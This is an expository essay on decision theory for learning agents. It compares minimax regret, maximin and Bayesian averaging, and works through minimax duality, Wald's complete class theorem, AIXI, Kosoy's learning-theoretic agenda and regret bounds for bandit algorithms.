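# Worst-case regret bounds and Bayesian averaging as standards for an optimal agent

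## What does each standard ask of an agent?

A theory of ideal agents describes how an agent should act while it is still learning about its environment. It needs a standard of success because a learner cannot do as well in every environment as an agent that knew the truth from the start. Two standards dominate the literature. The first requires low regret in every environment of some class, where regret is the amount an agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. The second assigns a probability to each environment and requires the highest expected utility, averaged across environments using those probabilities.

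Both standards come from statistics and predate research on artificial agents. Abraham Wald studied averaging over a subjective probability distribution in 1945. For people unwilling to specify such a distribution, he considered a rule based only on the worst outcome. In a 1951 review of Wald's book on the subject, Leonard Savage proposed using the worst regret instead. According to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), these three rules have become the most prominent in decision theory.

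### Environments, policies and values

An agent alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history, including the action just taken. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, possibly random, from the history.

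*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird in front of three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird cannot see. The hidden mechanism is the environment. "Always step on lever 3" is a policy, and so is "step on the lever with the best record two times out of three, otherwise pick at random". A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history. This probability is the product, over all steps, of the action's probability under the policy and the observation's probability under the environment.

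Utility is a number attached to a whole history, higher for histories the agent prefers. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, utility usually comes from rewards: each observation contains a number rₜ, here between 0 and 1. An endless sum of rewards can diverge, so theorists discount later ones. The commonest form is geometric discounting, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

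U = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The factor in front keeps U between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes the agent patient. At γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, so the agent effectively has a few hundred steps both to learn and to benefit from what it learned.

The value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected utility of following π in μ. Best(μ) is the highest value that any policy achieves in μ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes finitely many actions and observations and bounded rewards. Under these assumptions, some deterministic policy achieves Best(μ).

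A hypothesis class H and a prior w describe the agent's ignorance of its environment. H is the set of environments that a guarantee covers or that a prior gives weight to. The prior w assigns each environment μ in H a probability w(μ) before the agent observes anything. A problem is realizable if the true environment belongs to H.

Each policy has a value in each environment in H, and in general no policy has the highest value in all of them. Leike poses the problem of choosing a policy for a whole class of environments and deliberately leaves open how to weigh more reward in some against less in others. Dominance rules out a policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, and identifies choosing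 among the remaining options as the hard part.

Leike proves that no policy dominates any other once H contains all computable environments, so dominance rules out no policy. Suppose some rival dominated π. The two must differ somewhere, so there is a first history after which π gives a certain action more probability than the rival does. An environment can reproduce this history and then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes that action, and 0 forever if it does not. A short program can compute this environment, so it belongs to H, and π does better in it, which contradicts the supposed dominance. Ranking policies therefore requires a rule for turning the list of values into a single verdict, and different rules can give different rankings even in tiny problems.

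### One table, three verdicts

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) sets out the main rules for the simplest case, a single choice among finitely many acts when the state of the world is unknown. Here, acts correspond to policies, states to environments, and payoffs to values. In an example with three acts and two states, s1 and s2, the prior gives s1 probability 0.8.

| Act | Payoff in s1 | Payoff in s2 | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Regret in s1 | Regret in s2 | Largest regret |
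|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | **8** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **3** |

No act dominates another. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected utility under the prior, which means that it maximises

Σ w(μ) V(π, μ),

the sum running over all μ in H. Act a wins on this count with 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The verdict depends on the prior, of course. If p is the probability of s1, act a averages 10p and act b always pays 4, so a Bayesian switches from a to b once p falls below 0.4.

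Maximin needs no prior. It selects the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility, that is, the one that maximises the minimum of V(π, μ) over H. Here it selects act b, because b guarantees 4, while c guarantees 2 and a guarantees nothing.

Regret compares the agent with someone who knew the environment:

R(π, μ) = Best(μ) − V(π, μ).

In s1 the best payoff is 10, so act c, which pays 7, has regret 3. In s2 the best payoff is 4, and c has regret 2. The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret over the class, max R(π, μ) over all μ in H (for infinite classes, the least upper bound). The minimax regret of the class is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve:

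min over π of max over μ of R(π, μ).

Among the three acts it is 3, and c achieves it. The restriction to pure acts matters, though. An agent that plays a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4 has an expected regret of 2.4 in either state, and no other mixture has a lower maximum. (The figure 2.4 is also the Bayesian regret of the best act under a prior of 0.4 on s1, an instance of a general equality between minimax and average regret.)

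Bayesian regret is the average of a policy's regrets, weighted by the prior:

Σ w(μ) R(π, μ) = Σ w(μ) Best(μ) − Σ w(μ) V(π, μ).

The first sum on the right does not depend on π, so minimizing Bayesian regret is equivalent to maximizing average utility. In the table, the first sum is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and the Bayesian regrets of a, b and c are 0.8, 4.8 and 2.8. Ranking them from lowest to highest regret gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest average payoff.

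*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when Best(μ) is the same in every environment in the class, because regret is then a constant minus value. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose that in s2 the agent receives 10 extra units whatever it does, so the payoffs become (10, 10) for a, (4, 14) for b and (7, 12) for c. The regrets don't change, so minimax regret still selects c, and the Bayesian still takes a. Maximin, however, switches from b to a, even though the agent could not influence the windfall. On this point the regret standard is closer to the Bayesian one than to maximin, because the regret and Bayesian standards depend only on differences between policies within an environment.

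### What "low regret" can mean

When an agent acts over many steps, "low worst-case regret" can mean three different requirements. All three concern what happens as the agent's horizon grows, that is, as γ approaches 1 and the agent can spend more time learning. Since a patient agent should explore more than an impatient one, theorists let the policy depend on γ and write it as π_γ.

A uniform bound is the most demanding. It is a single function f, tending to zero as γ approaches 1, with

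R(π_γ, μ) ≤ f(γ) for every μ in H.

Researchers often state such bounds for the total undiscounted reward lost over m steps. They look for a total that grows more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. The bird's levers are an example of a multi-armed bandit, an environment in which the next reward depends only on the current action. Leike reports from the bandit literature that, with k levers, worst-case regret over m steps is of the order of √(km). For three levers and 10,000 steps, that is about 173 rewards, ignoring constants, or under 2 per cent of the number of steps. This bound holds whatever the levers' seed probabilities are.

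Similar bounds exist for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Leike cites a bound of order dS√(Am), ignoring logarithmic factors, for a process with S states and A actions. The factor d is the diameter, a measure of how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. The bound depends on the diameter because an agent that has left a good state must be able to return to it.

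A weaker demand is that regret vanish in each environment separately, at whatever rate that environment allows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this to define learnability: a class is learnable if for some family of policies π_γ,

R(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1, for each μ in H.

In a finite class this yields a uniform bound, because the largest of finitely many vanishing regrets also vanishes. An infinite class may have no such bound, as a password game from Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) shows if the password's length can vary. The agent types binary digits into a terminal, earns reward 1 per step once it has entered the right password, and has to start over after a wrong one. Let H contain one environment for every password of every finite length. An agent that tries the passwords one by one finds any given password after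 some finite time. The share of utility lost to that delay vanishes as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable.

But an agent with γ fixed at 0.999 may face any of the 1,048,576 passwords of 20 binary digits. An agent that already knew the password would type it in and get a value of about 0.98. Without that knowledge, an agent can make only a few hundred attempts before discounting makes further rewards nearly worthless, and its value averaged over all those passwords is below 0.0001. Its regret must therefore exceed 0.97 for at least one password. A more patient agent can handle 20 digits, but it fails in the same way on somewhat longer passwords. As patience increases, regret goes to zero in each environment, but the worst case over the class never improves.

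Minimax regret requires an agent to achieve the best possible worst case, which may still be bad. Leike gives an example from Marcus Hutter with two environments. In one, a first action α leads to reward 0 forever and a first action β to reward 1 forever; in the other, the rewards are swapped. If the agent plays α with probability q, its regrets in the two environments are q and 1 − q. It minimizes the larger of the two by tossing a fair coin, which gives a minimax regret of ½. This policy is optimal by the minimax standard at every value of γ, but the class is not learnable and no regret bound tends to zero.

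No uniform bound can lie below the minimax regret, so a vanishing uniform bound exists exactly when the minimax regret vanishes as γ approaches 1. Uniform bounds and learnability are both frequentist guarantees, meaning that they hold in each environment of the class, not only on average. When an author claims a "regret bound", it is useful to check which of these guarantees the theorem provides, over which class, and with what constants.

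### Counting mistakes instead of losses

Sample complexity measures learning in units of experience: how much of it an agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. In the version Leike gives, one picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A policy has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there are at most C(ε, δ) time steps t at which

Best(μ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ) > ε,

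where hₜ is the history so far and both values count only rewards from that point on. For Markov decision processes Leike quotes a bound of order T log(1/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)³), T being the number of transitions with non-zero probability. Halving the tolerance thus multiplies the bound by four, and doubling the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) multiplies it by eight.

A sample-complexity bound resembles a regret bound, but regret compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start. Sample complexity compares it, at each step, with the best continuation from its current situation, even if its own mistakes led it there.

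### AIXI and the learning-theoretic agenda

The best-known agent built on the averaging standard is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypothesis class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below. Its prior weights are proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI is, by definition, a Bayes-optimal policy for this prior. Averaging the environments by their weights gives a single mixture environment ξ, with V(π, ξ) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ), and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) defines AIXI as a policy that is optimal in ξ. AIXI needs no separate learning rule because Bayes' theorem updates the weights as observations arrive. It explores whenever the expected benefit of knowing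 more exceeds the expected loss of reward from exploring. No computer can run AIXI, and its definition doesn't determine a single policy, since program length depends on the programming language and several actions may tie for best.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, as a foundation for proving that an AI design is aligned with its users' values. It starts from AIXI and lists what AIXI lacks, including frequentist guarantees. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy observes that AIXI is optimal on average by construction but need not be optimal in any sense in any particular environment. The agenda therefore looks for results, typically regret bounds, that hold in each environment. Kosoy still uses priors, but considers a high average alone too weak a guarantee. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take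 on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret relative to some natural prior.

Both camps accept that agents should have utility functions. Regret is a difference between two expected utilities, so a regret bound requires specifying what the agent values and computing V(π, μ). Kosoy lists AIXI's reliance on expected utility under the heading "Nonproblem", arguing that control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory have all built successfully on it. The camps disagree about how to combine the values a policy gets in different environments when the true environment is unknown.

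*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes intermediate rules for a planner who can place lower and upper probabilities on the states but no exact ones. The planner can compute each act's average welfare under every admissible prior and choose the act whose lowest average is highest, or compute average regret and choose the act whose highest average is lowest. These rules reduce to Bayesian averaging when only one prior is admissible, and to maximin and minimax regret when every prior is. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies a similar idea within each hypothesis, which is a set of probability distributions judged by its worst member. Kosoy points out that even this can be rewritten as ordinary expected-utility maximisation in a zero-sum game against an adversary called Murphy.

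## When does a worst-case guarantee equal an average over some prior?

Murphy, the opponent in Kosoy's rewriting of infra-Bayesianism, is a version of an older device, an imaginary adversary that chooses the environment to make the agent's regret high. If the adversary chooses after seeing the policy, the agent incurs its worst-case regret. If the adversary moves first, it must commit to a probability distribution over environments, which amounts to a prior, and the agent incurs Bayesian regret. In a wide range of problems, the order of moves makes no difference when both play optimally, so minimax regret equals the Bayesian regret of the best policy under one particular prior.

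### An average cannot exceed a maximum

Write B(π, w) for the Bayesian regret Σ w(μ) R(π, μ). The weights add up to 1, so for every policy and every prior

B(π, w) ≤ max over μ of R(π, μ).

A fixed policy's Bayesian regret under any prior is at most its worst-case regret, and the two are equal when the prior puts all its probability on the policy's worst environment. The worst-case regret is therefore the policy's largest Bayesian regret over all priors, as *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves for classes of Markov decision processes.

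A uniform regret bound thus covers every Bayesian at once, whatever their prior. The inequality also gives lower bounds. Choosing the best policy on each side yields, for every w,

min over π of B(π, w) ≤ minimax regret.

One prior under which even the Bayes-optimal policy does badly is enough to show that a class is hard. In the password game, that prior gave equal weight to every 20-bit password.

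In the three-act table, act a has regret 0 in state s1 and 4 in state s2, while act b has regret 6 in s1 and 0 in s2. Act c has the same payoffs as a fair coin toss between a and b, so an agent that may randomise can ignore it. The Bayesian regrets of a and b depend on the prior as follows.

| Prior probability of s1 | Bayesian regret of a | Bayesian regret of b | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
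| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | **2.4** |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is a lower bound on minimax regret, and the highest is 2.4. Playing a with probability 0.6 and b otherwise gives regret 2.4 in either state, so the minimax regret is exactly 2.4.

### The minimax theorem for regret

The general statement is

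min over π of max over μ of R(π, μ) = max over w of min over π of B(π, w).

For finite problems, the minimax regret equals the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy under the least favourable prior, the prior that makes this Bayesian regret largest. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives this equality from John von Neumann's minimax theorem by treating the experimenter and nature as players in a game.

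With finitely many environments, a geometric argument shows why the equality holds. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its regrets in the different environments. The agent may randomise, and tossing a coin between two policies gives a point on the line between them, so these points form a convex set. Let v be the minimax regret. No policy has regret below v in every environment, so this set does not meet the region where all coordinates are below v. That region is also convex, so a flat surface separates the two sets, and the tilt of this surface assigns a weight to each environment. No weight can be negative, because the region below v extends downwards without limit in every coordinate, so the weights can be rescaled to add up to 1 and form a prior. Under that prior, every policy has Bayesian regret of at least v, and by the inequality above the best policy has at most v.

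In the example, the surface is the line 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ = 2.4, which passes through a at (0, 4) and b at (6, 0), and its coefficients are the least favourable prior. Without randomisation the argument fails, because isolated points do not form a convex set. Among the pure acts a, b and c, the minimax regret is 3, but a Bayesian's expected regret is at most 2.4 under every prior.

For infinite problems the theorem needs further conditions. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, use a version for a bounded function M(x, y) on two convex sets X and Y. If X is compact (roughly, closed and with no way to escape to infinity), and M is convex and continuous in x and concave in y, then

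inf over x of sup over y of M(x, y) = sup over y of inf over x of M(x, y).

Inf and sup are used here because a minimum or maximum may not exist. Expected regret is linear in the agent's randomisation and in the prior, so convexity and concavity hold automatically, and only compactness and continuity are restrictive.

Without them, the two sides of the equation can differ, as in the following example. An agent builds a wall of any whole-number height, then a flood of unknown whole-number height arrives. The reward is 1 if the wall holds and 0 if it does not. However the agent randomises, a high enough flood overtops the wall with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the minimax regret is 1. But under any prior over floods, a tall enough wall holds with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent can make Bayesian regret negligible. The two sides therefore differ by 1, the largest gap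 possible with these rewards.

The agents of the previous section, with finitely many actions and observations and geometric discounting, avoid this problem. Two deterministic policies that agree for the first m steps differ in value by at most γ^m, so value varies continuously with the policy. Only finitely many actions are available after each history, so the set of randomised policies is compact. The equality therefore holds at each γ for any class H, with the right-hand side taken as the supremum over priors on finitely many environments. This means a vanishing uniform bound exists exactly when the Bayesian regret of Bayes-optimal policies vanishes at a rate that does not depend on the prior. The game with passwords of every length has no such bound. Under any single prior, Bayesian regret vanishes as γ approaches 1, but at each γ close to 1 some prior on longer passwords keeps it high.

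The equality also reveals something about the minimax policy itself. Let π* be a minimax policy, w* a least favourable prior, and v their common value. Then

v = min over π of B(π, w*) ≤ B(π*, w*) ≤ max over μ of R(π*, μ) = v,

so all the terms are equal. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses this chain for a Gaussian experiment with one unknown quantity confined to a bounded interval, where Wald's theorems guarantee that both π* and w* exist. From the first inequality, a minimax policy is Bayes-optimal under w*. From the second, w* gives weight only to environments where the regret of π* is at its maximum. This is why the policy in the example has equal regrets in the two states, and one can find it by solving 6(1 − q) = 4q for the probability q of playing a.

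The same theorem applies to utility, so maximin also equals expected utility under a worst prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret because an adversary who minimises utility may choose a world in which every reward is zero. In the example, the worst prior for utility can put all its probability on s2, where the agent gets at most 4 and has nothing to learn.

### Wald's complete class theorem

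The link between the two standards extends beyond minimax policies to any policy that no other dominates. The geometric argument still works if the region below v is replaced with the region below that policy's own regrets. No policy has lower regret in every environment, so a separating surface again exists, and its weights form a prior under which the chosen policy is Bayes-optimal. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) states that every undominated rule is Bayes when there are finitely many states and losses are finite. Conversely, every rule that is Bayes under a prior with positive weight on each state is undominated, because a dominating rival would have a better average.

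Wald extended this to infinite sets of states, and theorems of this kind are called complete class theorems. One version, in Duanmu and Roy's survey, assumes that the unknown parameter lies in a compact region of Euclidean space. The data's probability density must be continuous in both the data and the parameter, and the loss from each action must be continuous in the parameter. The set of actions must be compact under a distance defined by their losses, and each prior must have exactly one Bayes rule. Under these conditions, for any rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state.

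Without compactness, an undominated rule may be a limit of Bayes rules without being one itself. Suppose a statistician sees one measurement x, normally distributed around an unknown θ with variance 1, and wants to estimate θ with small squared error. Reporting x itself has an expected squared error of 1 whatever θ is, and no rule dominates it. A Bayesian whose prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance K reports xK/(K + 1) instead and has an expected squared error of K/(K + 1). As K grows, the estimate approaches x and the expected error approaches 1, but no proper prior reaches either. The minimax regret here still equals the supremum of the Bayesian regret over priors, although there is no least favourable prior.

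A theorem that Duanmu and Roy trace back to Wald shows that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule is a limit of Bayes rules for priors on finitely many states. The conditions are strictly positive densities, a mild form of continuity, a closed convex set of actions in Euclidean space, and a loss that is strictly convex in the action and grows without limit for extreme actions. The converse is false. Charles Stein showed that reporting the measurements themselves, which is a limit of Bayes rules, is dominated when one estimates three or more normal means together.

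Duanmu and Roy prove a result about rules that no rival beats by a fixed margin in every state. If the set of states is compact and expected losses are continuous, these rules are exactly the Bayes rules. Without these conditions, the result still holds for rules with finite expected losses if priors may use infinitesimal probabilities and "optimal" means optimal up to an infinitesimal amount.

The complete class theorem gives limited help in choosing a standard. Defenders of averaging can cite it because it implies that any sensible policy is Bayes for some prior, or nearly so. In the example, however, a, b, c and every mixture of them are Bayes for some prior, so the theorem rules out none of them, and choosing among them becomes a choice among priors.

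### From single choices to long games

The theorem is harder to apply in a sequential problem, because the agent can react to what it sees. Abernethy and colleagues studied online convex optimisation, where in each of T rounds a player picks a point f from a compact convex set, an adversary picks an outcome z, and the player sees z and suffers a loss that is convex in f. Regret has a different benchmark here, the single point that would have given the lowest total loss if played in every round. The adversary may react to the player's earlier moves, so the value of the game is a nested sequence of T minimisations and T maximisations.

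Their proof starts from the last round. Maximising over distributions of the last outcome is equivalent to maximising over the outcome itself, so the minimax theorem allows the two players to swap places in that round. Repeating the swap back to round 1 gives a game in which the adversary moves first throughout. It announces a joint distribution over the whole sequence of outcomes, and the player answers each round with the point that minimises expected loss given the past. This is how a Bayesian would play with that distribution as a prior. (Convexity of the loss does the work that randomisation does elsewhere; a player who randomises does not need it.)

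Abernethy and colleagues show that in many cases the regret that independent draws from a fixed source can force grows more slowly with T than the minimax regret, so the worst distribution is not of this kind. A least favourable prior may therefore have to include environments whose behaviour depends on the past.

The player in that game sees every outcome. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) dropped this assumption in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*. In partial monitoring, an adversary secretly fixes a sequence of outcomes. In each round, the learner picks one of k actions and observes only a signal that depends on the action and the outcome. In a bandit, for example, the signal is the loss of the chosen action, while in the game cops and robbers it is the losses of all the other actions.

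Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that minimax regret equals the worst Bayesian regret over priors on finitely many outcome sequences. Their result requires a finite set of actions but places no restriction on losses or signals. The proof replaces policies that randomise at every step with mixtures that draw a whole deterministic policy at the start. It shows that the set of these mixtures is compact, then exchanges minimum and maximum using Sion's generalisation of von Neumann's minimax theorem. They then bound Bayesian regret for all priors at once by measuring how much the learner finds out about the best action. For bandits with k levers, this shows that minimax regret over n rounds is at most √(2kn), half the best earlier bound. With three levers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 245, even if the levers' payoffs change arbitrarily over time.

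For reinforcement learning, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for finitely many Markov decision processes with finite states and actions, a known reward function and a finite horizon. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extend it to continuous states and actions. They describe each process by a parameter θ and assume that θ ranges over a compact metric space, that regret is bounded, and that each policy's regret varies continuously with θ. The adversary's choices, which are probability distributions over θ, then form a compact convex set, and average regret changes continuously with the distribution, so the minimax theorem applies. Lattimore and Szepesvári instead obtain compactness on the learner's side.

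The flood wall example doesn't meet Bongole and colleagues' conditions because the possible floods have no upper limit. Continuity can also fail in practice, because a policy's regret can jump when a tiny change in θ moves a reward from one exact action to another.

### A prior that nobody believes

Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish two interpretations of a distribution over environments, as the agent's belief and as nature's choice. A least favourable prior is nature's choice, so the equality does not imply that the agent believes it. This prior depends on the payoffs, whereas a belief about which state holds should not change just because a payoff does. For example, if action a yielded 20 in s1 instead of 10, the regret of b there would rise from 6 to 16, and the least favourable probability of s1 would drop from 0.4 to 0.2.

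The least favourable prior also changes with the horizon. If two levers' success rates differ by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. Each trial of the worse lever loses Δ on average, so the agent loses roughly 1/Δ while learning which is better. But an agent with only n steps can't lose more than nΔ. The loss is greatest when these two amounts are equal, at a gap of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. As the horizon grows, the least favourable prior therefore shifts its weight towards levers with closer success rates.

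Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern numerically. They searched among Beta distributions, a family of priors for a success rate in which Beta(1, 1) is uniform and larger equal parameters concentrate the weight around one half. For two levers and γ = 0.9, the worst prior was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) on each lever, and both parameters increased with γ and with the number of levers. Since the worst prior changes with γ, we should not expect an agent with a single fixed prior, such as AIXI, to be minimax at every horizon. *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit* (2017) explains the symmetry between levers for normally distributed rewards. The lowest achievable Bayesian regret is a concave function of the prior, and swapping the levers leaves it unchanged, so averaging a worst prior with its mirror image gives a symmetric worst prior.

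Even an agent with the right prior can fail to be minimax. Under the prior of 0.4 on s1, acts a and b are both Bayes-optimal, but a has regret 4 in s2 and b has regret 6 in s1. Only particular mixtures achieve 2.4 in both states, and the Bayesian calculation can't identify them because every mixture has the same average regret under this prior. Every prior has a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy, which is what a planning program will often return. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that in problems with finitely many policies, at least two best responses tie under the least favourable prior, and the minimax policy has to mix them. If a minimax policy exists and the least favourable prior has only one Bayes-optimal policy, that policy is certain to be minimax.

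The choice of prior can affect worst-case performance. In tests with 16 randomly generated decision processes and a horizon of five steps, Kleine Buening and colleagues' minimax policy did much better in the worst case than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior.

### Existence without an algorithm

A duality proof can show that a policy with a certain worst-case regret exists without showing how to compute it. In *Bandit Convex Optimization*, Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015) studied a learner who minimises changing convex functions on an interval and sees only the value at the point it chose. They proved that minimax regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, which partly settled a problem that had been open for a decade. To prove this, they solved the Bayesian version with a variant of Thompson sampling, a method that draws an environment from the posterior and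 acts as if it were the true one. The proof yields no algorithm for the original problem.

*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) reports that in d dimensions, duality arguments eventually gave a regret bound of about d^2.5 √n. The first algorithm with polynomial running time and regret of √n times a polynomial in d had a bound of d^10.5 √n, which is a hundred million times larger when d = 10. Online Newton step, a different algorithm, later matched the duality bound up to logarithmic factors, so the existence proof had identified an achievable bound well before anyone had a practical way to reach it.

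Computing the least favourable prior directly is feasible only for small problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues do it for finite classes by repeatedly choosing a prior, finding its Bayes-optimal policy, and using that policy's regrets to rule out priors. Each round discards at least a third of the remaining priors by volume with high probability, but it requires solving a Bayesian planning problem exactly, and the number of adaptive policies grows very quickly with the horizon. According to *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent* (2017), finding the exact minimax strategy is virtually impossible even with two levers once there are more than four steps.

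### Bayesian algorithms with worst-case guarantees

Two more recent lines of work keep the Bayesian machinery but give up on solving the whole game exactly. Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, invent a new belief in every round. Their algorithm, adaptive posterior sampling, stores only a distribution q over which of N actions is best, starting with equal probabilities. Before each round it searches for the joint belief about the environment and the best action that maximises

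(expected regret this round) − (1/η) × (expected divergence of the new posterior from q).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and η is a learning rate. The maximising belief describes a worst-case environment for this round, in which the agent does badly and learns little about the best action. The agent samples an action from q, observes the result, and updates this invented belief using Bayes' theorem. The posterior over the best action becomes the new q, and the agent discards everything else.

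The guarantee follows from a short accounting argument. Fix any action i as the benchmark. The probability q(i) starts at 1/N and cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm rises by at most log N over the whole run. In each round, the regret relative to i minus 1/η times the expected rise in log q(i) is at most the maximised objective, whatever the environment does. Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ (log N)/η + the expected sum of the maximised objectives.

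The per-round inequality depends on a duality result. Xu and Zeevi prove that strong convexity is enough to make the best response to a worst-case adversary a minimax decision, because it makes that best response unique. In the two-act example, adding a small penalty (q − ½)² to the agent's regret, where q is now the probability of act a, gives each prior p on s1 a single best response, q = ½ + (10p − 4)/2. The least favourable prior moves from 0.4 to 0.42, and the best response to it is q = 0.6, the mixture that the Bayesian calculation could not identify without the penalty. In Xu and Zeevi's algorithm, the divergence term has the same role as this penalty.

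For bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, they derive a simplified version that needs no search. If the agent picked a lever that had probability p, the lever's new probability is

(1 − e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η/p)) after a reward of 1, and
(1 − e^η) / (1 − e^(η/p)) after a reward of 0,

with the other probabilities rescaled in proportion. For the bird with three levers and η = 0.1, a lever with probability 0.333 goes to 0.367 after a success and to 0.301 after a failure. With a suitable η, regret over T steps is at most 2√(2(K + 2)T log K) for K levers, even against an adversary. For three levers and 10,000 steps this is about 663, compared with the 245 that Lattimore and Szepesvári proved to be achievable without saying how.

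In Xu and Zeevi's experiments, their algorithm roughly matched Thompson sampling on 16 levers with fixed success rates. To create an environment without statistical regularity, they took rewards from 16 horizontal lines of a Jackson Pollock painting, and the algorithm beat EXP3, the usual choice for adversarial bandits. When the success rates of four levers followed sine curves, the algorithm adapted to the changes, while ordinary Thompson sampling kept choosing levers that were no longer the best because it assumes a fixed environment. The best learning rate varied from problem to problem, so tuning still takes some of the effort that choosing a prior would.

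*An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) uses one prior throughout but puts it on the adversary's future moves. The learner sees the rewards of all N actions after each round. It then samples a future from this prior, adds the sampled rewards to each action's total so far, and picks the action with the highest sum. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action will turn out best in the end. The approach generalises a 2016 result by Nick Gravin and co-authors, who solved a discounted game with three actions exactly. They found that the learner's optimal strategy is Thompson sampling of this kind, with the adversary's optimal strategy as the prior.

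Terenin and Negrea split regret into the regret that the learner expects under its prior and an excess that arises because the real adversary differs from the imagined one. To choose the prior, they look for an equalising adversary, for which every action has the same expected next reward given the past. All learners have the same regret against such an adversary, so this regret is a lower bound on the minimax regret.

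Suppose, for example, that each action earns +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin toss in every round. Any learner expects a total of 0, but with ten actions and 10,000 rounds the best action's total averages about 154, so no learner can guarantee a regret much below 154. Terenin and Negrea replace the coins with normal variables of variance σ², which are easier to analyse. They bound the expected regret under the prior by σ√(2T log N) and the excess by (2/σ)√(2T log N). They give the total as 2√(T log N), but minimising the sum of these two bounds over σ gives 4√(T log N), at σ = √2. Both totals grow at the optimal rate. With the larger constant, the guarantee for ten actions and 10,000 rounds is about 607, within a factor of four of the lower bound.

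The method also works for some infinite sets of actions. Suppose actions are points between 0 and 1, and reward functions stay within ±β and have slopes of at most λ. Then sampling imagined futures from a suitable random-function prior gives regret of order β√(T log(1 + λ)). Terenin and Negrea expect a matching lower bound but do not derive one.

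## How do bits of information translate into regret?

Many regret bounds contain a logarithm that measures information. In Xu and Zeevi's bound for an agent with N actions, log N limits how far the agent's belief in any one action can rise. A forecaster's regret can be measured in bits. For an agent that acts, regret is lost reward, and the amount lost per bit depends on what the agent's actions reveal.

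### The mixture bound

A forecaster sees a sequence one observation at a time and, before each one, assigns probabilities to its possible values. The logarithmic loss is −log₂ p when the value that occurs had probability p, which is 1 bit for p = ½ and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence x gives the forecaster's probability for all of x, so the total loss is −log₂ of that probability. Up to rounding, this is the length in bits of x after compression by a program that uses the forecasts. Information theorists call regret under this loss "redundancy".

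Let the forecaster use the Bayesian mixture ξ(x) = Σ w(μ) μ(x). For every hypothesis μ in the class,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x), and therefore

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w(μ)).

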